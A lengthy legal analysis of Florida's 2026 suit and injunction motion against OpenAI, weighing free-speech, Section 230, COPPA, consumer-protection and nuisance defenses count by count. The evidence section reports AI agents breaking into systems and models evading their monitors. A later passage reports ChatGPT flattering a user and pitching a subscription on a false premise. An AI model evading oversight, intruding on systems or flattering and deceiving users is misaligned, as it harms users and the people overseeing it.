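OpenAI's only known response is a statement to the press. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". As of early December 2026, the judge does not appear to have held a hearing or ruled on the motion.

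### The state's evidence

Much of the new evidence concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The state cites a breach of the technology company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of U.S. government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models evading their monitors. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

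The state also quotes people with ties to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Rohrer's *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no other human activity is as dangerous. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, also mentions an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees. Both call for enforced slowdowns in the most advanced AI development if necessary.

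The state argues from these statements that OpenAI's leaders have asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Odysseus's sailors tied him so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

The statements are useful evidence that the danger is real, since OpenAI can hardly deny a risk that a board member has described in public. But they don't amount to consent to a court order. Someone can want a law that slows every company and still object to an order that stops only his own, and Pusateri's remark about the whole industry suggests that objection. The statements also differ in legal value. A court can often treat what a company or its directors say as the company's own admission, but Coxon had left OpenAI, and many of the letter's signers may never have worked there.

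OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This makes an emergency order seem less urgent, although the state can reply that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time. The pause also weakens any argument that a temporary stop is impossible.

### What Florida has to prove

The Florida Supreme Court set out the test in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrow* in 2021, when it ruled against a temporary injunction that a medical marijuana company had won. The party asking for the order must show:

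- a substantial likelihood of winning the case
- no adequate remedy at law, meaning that money paid later would not be enough
- irreparable harm without the order
- that the order would serve the public interest

The state has an advantage on the middle two elements. Florida appeals courts generally presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, as the Second District did in *Ware v. Polk County* in 2005. FDUTPA also expressly lets the attorney general sue to stop violations. The dispute should therefore mostly concern the first element.

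The state needs evidence to win an injunction, whereas allegations would be enough on a motion to dismiss. A news story about an incident is weaker evidence than testimony from someone who investigated it. The state must also be likely to win on a claim that justifies the particular order it seeks. For example, strong proof that OpenAI collected children's data would not justify an order to stop work on new models.

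For the wider orders, the state relies on nuisance law, calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". A Florida statute lets the attorney general seek a temporary injunction against a nuisance without posting a bond, which ordinarily compensates a defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. But the related definition of a nuisance refers to a "building, booth, tent, or place" that harms the community, and OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is none of these. The state would have to read "place" very broadly or rely on the older judge-made law of nuisance.

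### Nuisance law and prior restraint

The Supreme Court developed its modern rule against prior restraints in a nuisance case. In the 1920s, Minnesota let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a court used that law against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down the law, holding that the officials could sue for defamation after publication but the state could not stop the paper from publishing in the first place. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Court applied the same rule to a Texas nuisance law that let judges bar a theater from showing films that no court had yet found obscene.

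In *Chevaldina v. R.K./FL Management* (2014), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed a temporary injunction that, among other things, restricted a blogger's posts about a Miami real estate business. The Highlands County judge must follow that decision where it applies, unless the Sixth District has held otherwise.

The temporary orders Florida wants are especially hard to defend because they would take effect before the courts finish deciding whether the Constitution protects what they restrict. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from listing jobs under separate headings for men and women. One reason was that the order had not taken effect until the courts finished deciding whether the Constitution protected the headings.

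The state's best answer is *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a Florida case in which a state judge had restricted protesters outside an abortion clinic in Melbourne. The Supreme Court did not treat the order as a prior restraint, because the judge had issued it over the protesters' earlier unlawful conduct, not their message, and they could still express that message in other ways. The Court held that such an injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest, a test stricter than ordinary intermediate scrutiny but easier to pass than strict scrutiny. It upheld a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway but struck down a ban on signs that patients could see from inside.

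*Madsen* matters for nearly every order in the motion. Its test applies if the state can describe an order as a response to past violations that leaves OpenAI free to communicate any idea. An order that depends on what ChatGPT tells people is instead subject to strict scrutiny and the objection from *Near*. These rules apply only if chatbot output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*.

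### A chatbot that cannot say "I"

OpenAI would argue that a ban on first-person language directly regulates words. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who wore a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft. The Court rejected California's argument that he could have made his point more politely, reasoning that the choice of words carries its own meaning and that banning particular words risks suppressing ideas.

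The state can respond that its order would not suppress any idea, because ChatGPT could give the same recipe, diagnosis or political argument without calling itself "I". The state alleges that the human-like manner leads lonely people to treat software as a friend, whatever the subject. On that view, the order is a content-neutral rule about how a product presents itself, and the *Madsen* test applies.

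This argument is respectable, but the order would probably fail that test too. If the problem is that people forget they are talking to a machine, OpenAI could remind them. California requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Such a notice burdens less speech than removing a pronoun from every conversation, and the state would need evidence that the notice doesn't work.

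This restriction would also be hard to draft. People ask ChatGPT to write cover letters, wedding speeches and short stories, most of which need the word "I". A ban on all first-person language would block users' own expression, so the court would have to limit it to ChatGPT's statements about itself. The court would then have to decide whether other things, such as apologies or jokes, count as human attributes.

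A narrower order barring ChatGPT from telling users that it is a person would be much easier to defend, because Conway accepted a similar theory in *Garcia*. The state would still need evidence that ChatGPT does this.

### Conversations that last too long

The order against prolonging conversations could cover, among other things, features outside the replies themselves, such as reminders to return or the lack of any suggestion to take a break. A judge could regulate these features without reading the replies, much as a judge could limit Instagram's notifications, so the *Madsen* test would be the strictest one likely to apply.

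The other is what ChatGPT writes, such as a closing question or an offer to do more. Here the order would apply to the content of replies, and some of those questions are useful. A good tutor asks a student to explain the last step. A chatbot that is told about chest pain should probably ask how long it has lasted, and one talking to a suicidal user shouldn't end the conversation quickly to comply with a court order.

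The state asks the court to stop OpenAI from prolonging conversations only when its purpose is to keep users engaged. That limit helps protect tutoring, where follow-up questions are meant to teach, but it makes the forbidden conduct hard to identify. Florida's rules of civil procedure require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and an engineer reviewing a follow-up question can't easily tell whether a court would find it helpful or manipulative. The state would do better to ask for particular changes, such as a limit on session length for teenagers.

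In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let most of a California law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors stand for the time being. The court would not assume that every personalized feed is expressive, but it blocked a rule about displaying the number of "likes" because that rule depended on content. A Florida judge could similarly grant part of the requested order on prolonging conversations and deny the rest.

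### Keeping minors off ChatGPT

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants*, the video game case, the Supreme Court held that children have their own free speech rights and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. It also doubted that a state could bar children from receiving speech without their parents' prior consent. The order Florida seeks would go further by keeping 17-year-olds off ChatGPT even if their parents wanted them to use it.

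*Brown* does not automatically subject Florida's request to strict scrutiny, however. California had singled out violent games, whereas Florida would bar minors from all of ChatGPT, including its help with algebra. A rule that covers every subject equally is usually content-neutral, even if it blocks more speech, because the Court worries most about governments that favor some messages over others. Breadth still counts against such a rule under intermediate scrutiny. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the justices assumed that a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media was content-neutral but struck it down because it blocked so much lawful speech.

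The state can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Texas case on age checks for pornographic websites. The Supreme Court's use of intermediate scrutiny there depended on minors having no right to see material that is obscene for children. Minors do have a right to most of what ChatGPT produces, so *Paxton* does not support barring them from using it. The Court also accepted that adults may have to prove their age, and the decision would far better support an order to verify ages and limit sexual content for minors.

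A better precedent for the state concerns its own 2024 social media law, which bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15. It applies to platforms that many young people use for hours a day and that have features such as endless scrolling. A federal trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. That November, the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to let Florida enforce it during the appeal. The majority thought the law was probably content-neutral, because it depends on a platform's features and not its subject matter, and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented because she considered the law plainly unconstitutional.

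In a decision of that kind, a court predicts who will win but does not settle whether the law is valid. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the opposite prediction about a Mississippi social media law in August 2025. He agreed to leave the law in force for the moment but wrote, only for himself, that it was likely unconstitutional.

Even if the Eleventh Circuit majority was right, its reasoning doesn't support an order as broad as the one the state wants. The legislature did not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, and it let parents decide for 14- and 15-year-olds. The attorney general is asking a single judge to impose a stricter rule on a chatbot than the legislature chose for Instagram. The majority also thought it important that children could still use platforms without the addictive features. Florida's teenagers could likewise switch to another company's chatbot, which lightens the burden on their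 speech, but if they did, the order would protect few of them.

OpenAI could not defeat the injunction just because its competitors remain free to serve minors. In *Madsen*, protesters complained that the judge had restricted only people who opposed abortion, and the Court replied that an injunction naturally applies to the parties before the court. The court would have to consider whether a narrower order would work. OpenAI already offers parental controls that depend on linked accounts, so a judge could order OpenAI to require a linked parent account for every minor, or to turn off the memory feature for teenagers, before considering a ban.

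A woman made a much narrower request in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a private case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026). In April, she asked a court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend. She alleged that he had stalked her for months and used ChatGPT to generate dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Such an order would still prevent lawful uses of ChatGPT, but it would respond to one person's alleged abuse. Florida's would apply to every minor in the state, most of whom have done nothing wrong and may never have been harmed.

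### Data from children under 13

The order on children's data raises the fewest free speech problems. OpenAI could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using records of what doctors prescribe. But Vermont had aimed its law at drug companies' marketing and let others use the same records. An order based on COPPA would regulate how OpenAI obtains a child's information, regardless of what OpenAI or the child wants to say, so it would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. Protecting young children's privacy is an important interest, and requiring a parent's consent first directly serves it.

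OpenAI's better objections are about the statute, particularly whether it actually knew that children under 13 were using ChatGPT. The order could also affect more people than its wording suggests, because data collection allegedly starts with the first message and OpenAI might have to check every user's age before letting them type. After *Paxton*, that burden on adults is less likely to defeat the order, though *Paxton* concerned pornography, not a general-purpose tool.

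### Safety claims and required warnings

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so an order against it would not have to pass strict scrutiny. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court also suggested that the usual rule against prior restraints may not apply to commercial speech, since companies have strong financial reasons to keep advertising. The orders on misleading advertising and children's data are the easiest of the six for the state to defend.

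Uthmeier wants OpenAI to stop calling ChatGPT "safe, accurate or reliable", but such a claim can be true of a specific task. ChatGPT may be reliable at converting miles to kilometers, for example. A judge could more safely forbid particular statements that the state has proved misleading, such as an advertisement that promises expert answers without mentioning errors. An order against Altman must also distinguish advertising from opinion. The Constitution protects what he says about public issues, such as the future of AI, in an interview or before Congress far more strongly than it protects a sales pitch.

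The state did not include warnings among the six orders, but the Florida Attorney General asked in June for a permanent order against failing to disclose ChatGPT's risks. Such an order would make OpenAI speak, and compelled speech normally faces strict scrutiny. Under an exception from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs.

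The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would easily pass this test, and OpenAI already displays a similar notice. A warning that ChatGPT causes addiction or cognitive decline would be much harder to defend. The Texas law in *Paxton* originally required pornographic websites to warn that pornography harms the brain. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, blocked those warnings in 2024 because the science was in dispute, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling. A court might accept a warning that mentioned only the link the MIT Media Lab study found between heavier use and loneliness, but that warning would alarm few users.

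### Whether building a model is speech

OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects the process of creating speech as well as the result. A law against writing books would be unconstitutional even if existing books remained available. In *Buehrle v. City of Key West* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit held that both tattooing and the finished tattoo are protected expression, and required the city to support its limit on tattoo shops with real evidence. FIRE contends that a chatbot's replies express the choices of the people who built it. If so, OpenAI can argue by analogy that training the model is also protected, because OpenAI makes those choices during training.

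Computer code is a closer comparison. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It held that code is speech because programmers communicate through it, but upheld an order against posting the program online. The judges applied a form of intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the code did when someone ran it, not anything it communicated. OpenAI's position is weaker than the programmer's in one way, because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody writes or reads as a message.

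The state's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The owners objected because the closure would also stop them from selling books. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because prostitution has nothing to do with expression and the law applied to any building used for it. Florida can make the same argument about an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, because the break-in expresses nothing and the state would object to it just as much if the model could not produce text.

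*Arcara* fits the agent incidents well, except that the bookstore's owners could sell the same books at another address, while an order against developing models would apply to OpenAI everywhere. That difference may lead a judge to apply intermediate scrutiny instead of none. *Arcara* fits less well if the state justifies the halt by what future models might tell teenagers about suicide, since the order would then prevent speech because of its content.

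OpenAI probably has stronger objections to the halt on development than the First Amendment. The ten counts are mostly about ChatGPT's effect on its users, which is a different problem from a software agent attacking a coding service, and Florida courts generally don't grant relief that the pleadings did not seek. The state will answer that the complaint asks for an end to OpenAI's unfair practices and the nuisance, and that it accused the company in June of neglecting research into the dangers of advanced AI. The state could also amend the complaint, which would be safer.

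A temporary injunction normally keeps things as they are until trial. This one would stop work OpenAI was doing before the suit began, much of it in California, and might cost the company an enormous amount of money. Florida's rules let the judge excuse the state from posting a bond, so OpenAI might recover none of that money even if it won.

The word "independent" is also a problem because the state wants guardrails that a third party has approved, according to Slashdot, and an enforceable order would have to name that party and the standard it should apply. If a court treated model-building as expression, requiring an outsider's permission with no clear standard would look like a licensing system for speech, which the Supreme Court has long rejected. A requirement that OpenAI let outside experts test each model for specific hacking abilities before release would be easier to defend against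 both objections.

### Appeals from a grant or a refusal

The losing side can appeal at once, because Rule 9.130 covers orders denying injunctions as well as orders granting them. It would have 30 days to file. The appeals judges would defer to the trial judge on disputed facts but decide legal questions afresh, including any constitutional ones. During the appeal, the rest of the case could continue in Highlands County, but the judge could not enter a final judgment.

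An appeal by OpenAI would not automatically suspend the injunction, so the company would have to ask the trial judge for a stay, and then the Sixth District if the judge refused. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Socialist Party of America v. Skokie* (1977) would help OpenAI seek a stay of any order that restrains speech. An Illinois judge had forbidden a neo-Nazi group to march in a village where many Holocaust survivors lived, and the state's higher courts refused to lift the order during the appeal. The justices held that a state must either review such a restraint immediately or suspend it until the appeal is over. OpenAI could use that rule against the ban on first-person language, but it would help much less against an order about children's data.

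## Which defenses remain open to OpenAI, count by count

As of early December 2026, the press appears not to have reported any answer or motion to dismiss from OpenAI in Highlands County. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) covers the latest reported filing, the state's September request for an injunction. The best guides to how OpenAI will answer the ten counts are its motions in the Florida State shooting suits and the rulings on similar claims against other companies.

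### How similar cases came out

In the most recent of those rulings, in September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

| Case | Who wrote the words | Defense | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. America Online* (2001) | A chat-room user | Section 230 | Motion to dismiss, then appeal | AOL won |
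| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) | Facebook users | Section 230 | Motion to dismiss, then appeal | Meta won |
| Google Play Store (2026) | Google wrote the advertising, outsiders made the apps | Section 230 | Motion to dismiss | Google won, but the plaintiffs may amend |
| Kentucky's TikTok suit (2026) | Users made the videos, TikTok made the safety claims | Section 230 and First Amendment | Motion to dismiss | Suit continues |
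| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Scammers and, allegedly, Meta's AI | Section 230 | Motion to dismiss | Defense failed at that stage; suit later failed under securities law |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | A chatbot | First Amendment | Motion to dismiss | Most claims continued, then settled |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | ChatGPT | Defamation law | After the exchange of evidence | OpenAI won |
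| *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) | Google's chatbots | Defamation law | Motion to dismiss | Suit continues |
| *Joshi v. OpenAI* (2026) | ChatGPT | First Amendment, no duty, not a product | Motion to dismiss | Undecided |

The companies that won on Section 230 all faced claims over content that third parties had created. No court has ruled on the statute in any of the four chatbot cases.

Section 230 and the First Amendment are much stronger defenses against some of Florida's counts than others. In the next table, "strong" means the defense would probably defeat the claim, "arguable" means it could succeed or fail, and "weak" means it will probably fail.

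| Counts | Section 230 | First Amendment | Other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| III and IX, over advertising | Weak | Weak for specific claims, strong for opinions | Puffery: arguable. Missing detail in Count IX: strong |
| I, II and V–VIII, over features | Weak | Weak for age checks, arguable for flattery | No common-law damages for the public's injuries (V–VIII): strong |
| I, II and V–VIII, over replies | Weak for new text, arguable for summaries, strong for quotations | Arguable | Same as for features |
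| IV, over children's data | Weak | Weak | Preemption by COPPA: weak. No actual knowledge: arguable |
| X, nuisance | Depends on the conduct | Depends on the conduct | *Penelas*: arguable |

### Deception and fraud: Counts III and IX

Section 230 should give OpenAI little protection for its own advertising. OpenAI posted the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", so the information did not come from another provider.

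The Play Store ruling may look like a problem for the state, because the judge found that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' claims even though Google had also written its own advertising. The plaintiffs had complained about "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to take money from people they have befriended online.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that Section 230 bars claims over general statements about safety but not over specific promises. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the court allowed a family to sue an anonymous messaging app for breaking its promise to unmask and ban users who harassed others. Their son had died by suicide after receiving abusive messages. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the court held that Section 230 barred a claim over the dating app's statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment", which the judges treated as a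 general description of how Grindr moderated its users.

The Play Store ruling would help OpenAI only if a court first decided that ChatGPT's replies came from someone else. The plaintiffs in that case alleged that Google's safety claims were false because of apps other people had made, while Florida says OpenAI's are false because of what ChatGPT itself writes and how OpenAI built it. The ruling is also one trial judge's decision, and the plaintiffs in that case may file an amended complaint.

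The First Amendment defense is also weak, because misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. Judge Gabhart of the Scott Circuit Court let Kentucky challenge TikTok's statements about its safety tools for that reason. OpenAI will argue that some of the statements in Florida's complaint are not commercial. An advertisement showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm is clearly commercial, but Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" is an opinion on a public issue.

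Statements about a company's values fall somewhere between commercial speech and fully protected speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it. A Florida judge who followed *Kasky* could treat OpenAI's descriptions of its safety testing as commercial speech, even in a blog post.

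One of the quoted ChatGPT replies may also be commercial speech. Allan Brooks bought a subscription immediately after ChatGPT told him to, according to the Florida Attorney General. ChatGPT was proposing a sale on OpenAI's behalf, and it gave a false reason, that Brooks had made a mathematical discovery. Section 230 and the First Amendment are both weak defenses against a claim based on that reply. But Brooks lives in Canada, so Florida would need evidence that its own residents received similar pitches.

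OpenAI's better defense to the deception claims is puffery, a boast too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to rely on. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. In *Wasser v. Sasoni* (1995), Florida's Third District reached a similar result for a seller who had called an apartment building "very good" and "an excellent deal".

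OpenAI's statements vary in how easily a court could test them:

- The claim that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery. No measurement could prove it false.
- "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is a closer question. Nobody would take the pocket literally, but a customer might reasonably expect expert answers.
- "Helps keep teens safe by default" is harder to defend. The words "by default" suggest that protections work without anyone turning them on, whereas the state says parental controls do nothing until a family links its accounts.
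- The pledge to give safety researchers 20% of OpenAI's computing power is the most specific of all. But the state must show that it was likely to mislead consumers to their detriment, and few people choose a chatbot for that reason.

Puffery also isn't a defense to a claim about what an advertisement leaves out. The state's best example is OpenAI's social media posts promoting ChatGPT for managing health care. The state cites a study in which people using AI chatbots got diagnoses wrong as often as people working alone. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

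OpenAI can reply that it disclosed such risks in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where it acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. It can cite this passage as a warning to the public, although the state quotes it to prove that the company knew about the danger. The reply is fairly weak, since someone who sees a cheerful post on LinkedIn is unlikely to read a technical report.

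Count IX, for fraud, is much easier to attack under state law. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Butler v. Yusem* (2010) that fraud requires a speaker who knew the statement was false and an injury to someone who relied on it. The state pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness. Florida's procedural rules also require a plaintiff to plead fraud in detail, and the complaint doesn't date the LinkedIn post or name any Floridian who read it before using ChatGPT. A judge would probably dismiss this count and let the state amend it.

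The same gaps matter less under Count III. Florida's First District held in *Davis v. Powertel* (2000) that a plaintiff suing over deceptive trade practices does not have to prove that anyone actually relied on the deception. Judge Gabhart also declined to apply the pleading standard for fraud to Kentucky's consumer protection claims.

### Unfairness, negligence and strict liability: Counts I, II and V through VIII

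These six counts challenge both ChatGPT's features and its replies, and a judge may find that the federal defenses cover only part of a count. A count usually survives a motion to dismiss if any theory in it is sound, so OpenAI could win the argument about replies and still have to defend all six counts, although the ruling would limit what the state could prove at trial.

The missing age check is the clearest example of a feature for which the Section 230 and First Amendment defenses are both weak. A court can evaluate it without reading any conversations, and *Paxton* makes age-check requirements easier to defend. The memory feature raises a slightly harder speech question because it shapes what ChatGPT writes, but a court could order OpenAI to leave it off by default without restricting which subjects ChatGPT discusses.

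Flattery is the hardest feature to classify because it exists only in the words of a reply, but the state would call it a setting that affects every conversation, much like Instagram's notifications in the Massachusetts case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

OpenAI tuned the model, so Section 230 remains a weak defense to the flattery claim. The First Amendment defense is arguable because a legal duty to disagree more often would affect what ChatGPT writes about politics as well as mathematics. The state's best answer is that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025 and called the updated model's responses disingenuous. That makes it hard to describe the flattery as a message the company wanted to convey.

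Both federal defenses are weak against the claim that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline, because the alleged harm comes from letting software do the thinking, regardless of what the software writes. The state relies heavily on an MIT Media Lab experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. According to the complaint, activity fell by almost half among those using AI, and 83% of them could not remember a passage they had just written. But the study had only 54 participants, and lower activity while using a tool does not prove lasting damage. OpenAI would do better to challenge this evidence than to invoke either federal defense.

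The advertising cases suggest that the Section 230 defense for the replies themselves depends on how much of the text ChatGPT composed. The First Amendment defense is arguable because no court has settled whether chatbot output is speech.

Section 230 is an even weaker defense to Count VIII, for failure to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not protect a networking website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find rape victims and failed to warn its members. *Grindr* later limited that decision, but in both cases the danger came from other people, whereas Florida wants a warning about OpenAI's own software.

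State law offers better arguments against particular counts:

- Count I requires an injury that benefits to consumers do not outweigh and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. OpenAI can point to everything people gain from ChatGPT, but a judge will probably need evidence to weigh the two.
- Count II lacks the one-sided contract terms that its definition requires, so OpenAI has a strong defense unless the state amends the count or persuades the judge to use a broader definition.
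- Counts VII and VIII require a product. OpenAI has already denied in the shooting suits that ChatGPT is one, as Law360 reported.

### Whether the attorney general can collect common-law damages

OpenAI's best defense to Counts V through VIII may be that the state lacks authority to sue for the damages it seeks, an argument unrelated to speech or chatbots. Those counts rest on common law, the rules developed by judges, and the state wants damages for injuries to the public. FDUTPA lets the attorney general sue for consumers' actual damages, but no comparable statute covers ordinary negligence or product liability.

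In each of these counts, Florida asserts, without citing authority, that its attorney general may bring common-law claims "as the public interest requires". The wording closely follows *Florida ex rel. Shevin v. Exxon* (1976), in which a federal appeals court let Florida's attorney general sue oil companies on behalf of local governments that had not asked him to. The court recognized that he kept broad common-law powers. But those governments had allegedly overpaid for fuel themselves, so the decision does not establish that the attorney general can collect damages for a private person's injury.

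The state's suit against tobacco companies also helps OpenAI. In 1994, before Florida sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, the legislature passed a law giving the state its own claim for Medicaid spending. The Florida Supreme Court upheld most of that law in 1996. OpenAI can argue that the legislature would have had little reason to pass the law if the attorney general could already sue for the public's injuries.

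Florida could respond that it has losses of its own, such as the cost of police work and medical care after a shooting. The complaint mentions "severe economic costs", but only under the nuisance count and without any figures. In Kentucky, Judge Gabhart accepted that the attorney general could sue on behalf of the public, but she relied on his statutory authority to enforce Kentucky's consumer protection law. Unless Florida describes its own losses, this defense is strong against the damages claims.

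Filing deadlines could also limit what the state recovers. Florida shortened the deadline for most negligence suits to two years in 2023, and its deadlines apply to the state as well as to private plaintiffs. Since the state sued on June 1, 2026, much of the negligence claim probably cannot cover injuries before June 2024.

Florida law also bars plaintiffs from claiming punitive damages until a judge has found a reasonable basis for them in the evidence. The state only "reserves the right" to seek them in Counts VI through VIII, but its final list of requests asks the court to award them. OpenAI could have that request struck.

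### Children's data: Count IV

Neither federal defense fits Count IV well, because the count concerns how OpenAI obtains children's information, not what ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI also has a preemption defense under COPPA. Section 6502(d) bars states from imposing liability for an online operator's activities if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities" under COPPA's main provisions. The state relies on Florida law alone, according to WQCS. That helped it return the case to Highlands County, but it also makes this clause relevant, because the clause limits liability under state law.

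The closest precedent is *Jones v. Google*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2023. Children sued Google under several states' laws, alleging that YouTube had tracked them without their parents' consent. Google argued that COPPA preempted the claims because Congress had left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a state law forbidding the same conduct as COPPA is not inconsistent with it. The FTC told the court that it read COPPA's preemption clause the same way.

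*Jones* is only persuasive authority in Florida, but its reasoning fits Count IV closely because the count copies COPPA's requirements. OpenAI can try to distinguish *Jones* based on the remedies Florida seeks. COPPA lets a state attorney general sue in federal court, generally after notifying the FTC, for court orders and compensation. It does not expressly let states collect civil penalties, and Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. That argument is weak because preemption depends on how COPPA treats the operator's activities, and COPPA already treats this conduct as unlawful.

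OpenAI might also argue that the state cannot base its FDUTPA claim on COPPA because COPPA is not a law against unfair or deceptive practices. That argument is weak too, because COPPA treats a violation of its regulations as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI had actual knowledge. The state relies on reports that include research finding that 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds used AI chatbots. Such general awareness is some evidence, but under COPPA the operator must actually know it is collecting information from "a child". Evidence that children told ChatGPT their age or school grade would be stronger. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI knows what its software has processed, a question Judge Seeborg touched on briefly in *Bouck*. Lack of actual knowledge is an arguable legal defense, but it will probably not end the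 count on a motion to dismiss, because what a company knew is usually a question of fact.

If the state failed to prove actual knowledge, it might turn to Count I, which calls it unfair to offer a product "easily accessible to children without parental consent". That would make OpenAI's preemption defense much stronger, because the state would then be penalizing data collection that COPPA permits when a general-audience service does not know the user is a child. *Jones* protects state laws that match COPPA but gives much less support to those that demand more.

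### Public nuisance: Count X

Section 230 and the First Amendment apply to the nuisance count only as far as they apply to the conduct behind it. OpenAI's separate defense is based on *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which Miami-Dade County sued gun manufacturers.

The trial judge in *Penelas* dismissed the case for several reasons. Nuisance law did not cover the design and sale of a lawful product, and the manufacturers no longer controlled the guns when criminals used them. The county also could not recover money it had spent as a result of injuries to others. On appeal, the Third District added that only the legislature could adopt the kind of gun regulation the county wanted.

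That last point is the most useful part of *Penelas* for OpenAI. The attorney general wants a judge to decide how a widely used technology should work, and OpenAI can argue that Florida's legislature should make such rules. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

The argument about control is much weaker for a chatbot. A gun manufacturer no longer handles a gun after it leaves the factory, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it operates or rents. The company can change the model or close an account during a dangerous conversation.

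The state also has legal authority that the county lacked. Florida law bars local governments from regulating guns, which made the county's suit look like a way around the ban. No such ban limits the attorney general here, and a statute expressly lets him sue over nuisances. That statute doesn't establish that a chatbot is a nuisance, however. One statute the state cites, section 823.01, makes it a misdemeanor to maintain a nuisance that annoys the community or harms public health. It is broad, but OpenAI can argue that it punishes recognized nuisances and does not create new kinds. *Penelas* therefore gives OpenAI an arguable defense to the whole count and a stronger one to any order to redesign ChatGPT.

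### FDUTPA's exemptions

OpenAI may be able to use three exemptions in FDUTPA, which appear in section 501.212 of the Florida Senate's *2026 Florida Statutes* (2026).

The statute does not apply to conduct that federal or state law requires or "specifically" permits. OpenAI could raise this exemption against Count IV, since COPPA does not require parental consent when a general-audience service lacks actual knowledge of a child's age. The defense is weak because a law does not specifically permit conduct merely by not prohibiting it.

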